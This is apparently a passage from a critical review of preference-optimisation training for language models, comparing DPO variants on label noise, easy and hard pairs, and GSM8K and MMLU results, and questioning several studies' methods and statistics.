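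To test whether label noise explains the harm from hard pairs, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs in Argilla-7k. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that noise is not the main cause. But the test can only rule out the possibility that most of the labels were wrong. If 30 per cent were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70 per cent wrong. They ran the test only on Argilla-7k, the cleaner dataset. Hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling mistakes, so noise probably accounts for some of the harm there.

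*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tests robustness by swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth in the difficulty ranking. The paper describes this as 10 per cent mislabelling, but the preference labels don't change, so the test provides no evidence about wrong labels. With the swap, MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4 to 8.7, slightly below ordinary DPO's. MixDPO's benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on identifying exactly the right pairs.

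### What the interventions did to school mathematics

Two of these studies report GSM8K scores both before and after training, which makes them the most direct tests of whether easy pairs cause capability loss. In the table, the first two rows come from Liu and colleagues and the other two from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*.

| Starting model | Before | DPO on all pairs | FocalPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
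|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.7 | 75.4 | 72.6 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 30.5 | – | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on chats | 47.5 | 52.5 | – | 52.5 | 54.0 |

DPO lowered Mistral's score by 7 to 8 points in both studies but did not lower the Llama models' scores. The Mistral model and the fine-tuned Llama model trained on pairs from the same source, UltraFeedback, so having many pairs that are easy for a judge cannot be enough to cause the drop.

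FocalPO gives correct pairs a slightly larger share of the update. Scores fell about a point less than with DPO on Mistral and about three points more on Llama, so putting more emphasis on correct pairs did not consistently reduce ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Mistral model fell from 59.7 to 57.4 with DPO but only to 59.6 with FocalPO.

Selective DPO trains only on the easy pairs. On Mistral, it lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points, slightly more than DPO on the full dataset, even though it used about half as many pairs. This is the best evidence here for the easy-data explanation, because it shows that easy pairs can lower the score on their own. But the Llama model gained 5 points from the same kind of selection, the same as it gained from all the pairs. There was also no run on the hard half alone, which might have lowered Mistral's score just as much. All the GSM8K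 scores in this study are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 questions, so the difference between Selective DPO and DPO on Mistral may be only four answers.

MixDPO left Mistral's mathematics score unchanged despite using DPO on roughly the easiest 88 per cent of the pairs, so training on easy pairs need not leave a model worse at mathematics. The supervised stage at the end may have reversed a loss, or the learning rate may have been low enough to prevent one. The DPO model in the comparison was one Meng and colleagues had released, so it came from a different training run with its own settings.

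### Twenty losses on one task

Papers that introduce a new loss usually compare it with baselines from other groups, and the two DPO scores for Mistral show how much such baselines can vary. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reduced this problem by training with 20 losses in one codebase. Li trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with each loss, using pairs drawn from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. The comparison includes FocalPO and DPO-Positive but not AMaPO.

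The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test problems for the losses most relevant to easy pairs. The model scored 31.2 per cent before training.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| FocalPO | 47.0 | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 |

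When 19 alternatives are tested against DPO, one may appear better by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.0026. By that standard, none of the alternatives beat DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

This does not mean that the losses are equivalent. ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised learning, scored highest, but even its lead of 4.1 points was not significant in the corrected test. Li states that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 1 point, which cannot be right if a difference four times as large was not significant. Li also reports that a bug in the data sampler made 12 of the losses end training at identical values on every seed, which is hard to reconcile with a table in which every loss has accuracies that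 vary between seeds.

The hinge loss is the cleanest intervention on easy pairs in this group because pairs stop contributing to updates once their margins pass 1. Its average was almost identical to DPO's, but the runs lasted only about 150 updates, so few pairs may have reached that margin.

Li's SimPO runs accidentally tested the opposite intervention, letting easy pairs keep their weight. Li used a β of 0.1, far below the recommended range. With Li's target of 0.5, a pair's weight falls to one half only when the chosen response leads by 5 nats per token, a probability ratio of about 150 per token. Nearly every pair must therefore have kept a weight of about 0.6 for the whole run, however well the model ranked it. SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, where Li trained only small added matrices, SimPO with the same settings reached 85.8 per cent and beat DPO's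 83.9. Keeping the weight on easy pairs therefore did not reliably reduce accuracy, though SimPO also differs from DPO in having no reference model.

All 20 loss functions improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the task it trained on, so these scores measure how much ability each one added. To check whether training harmed other abilities, Li tested a smaller group of methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, on three general reasoning tests. None of them moved the model's average by more than 0.29 points from its starting value of 59.30, so there was almost no decline that a different weighting of the pairs could have prevented.
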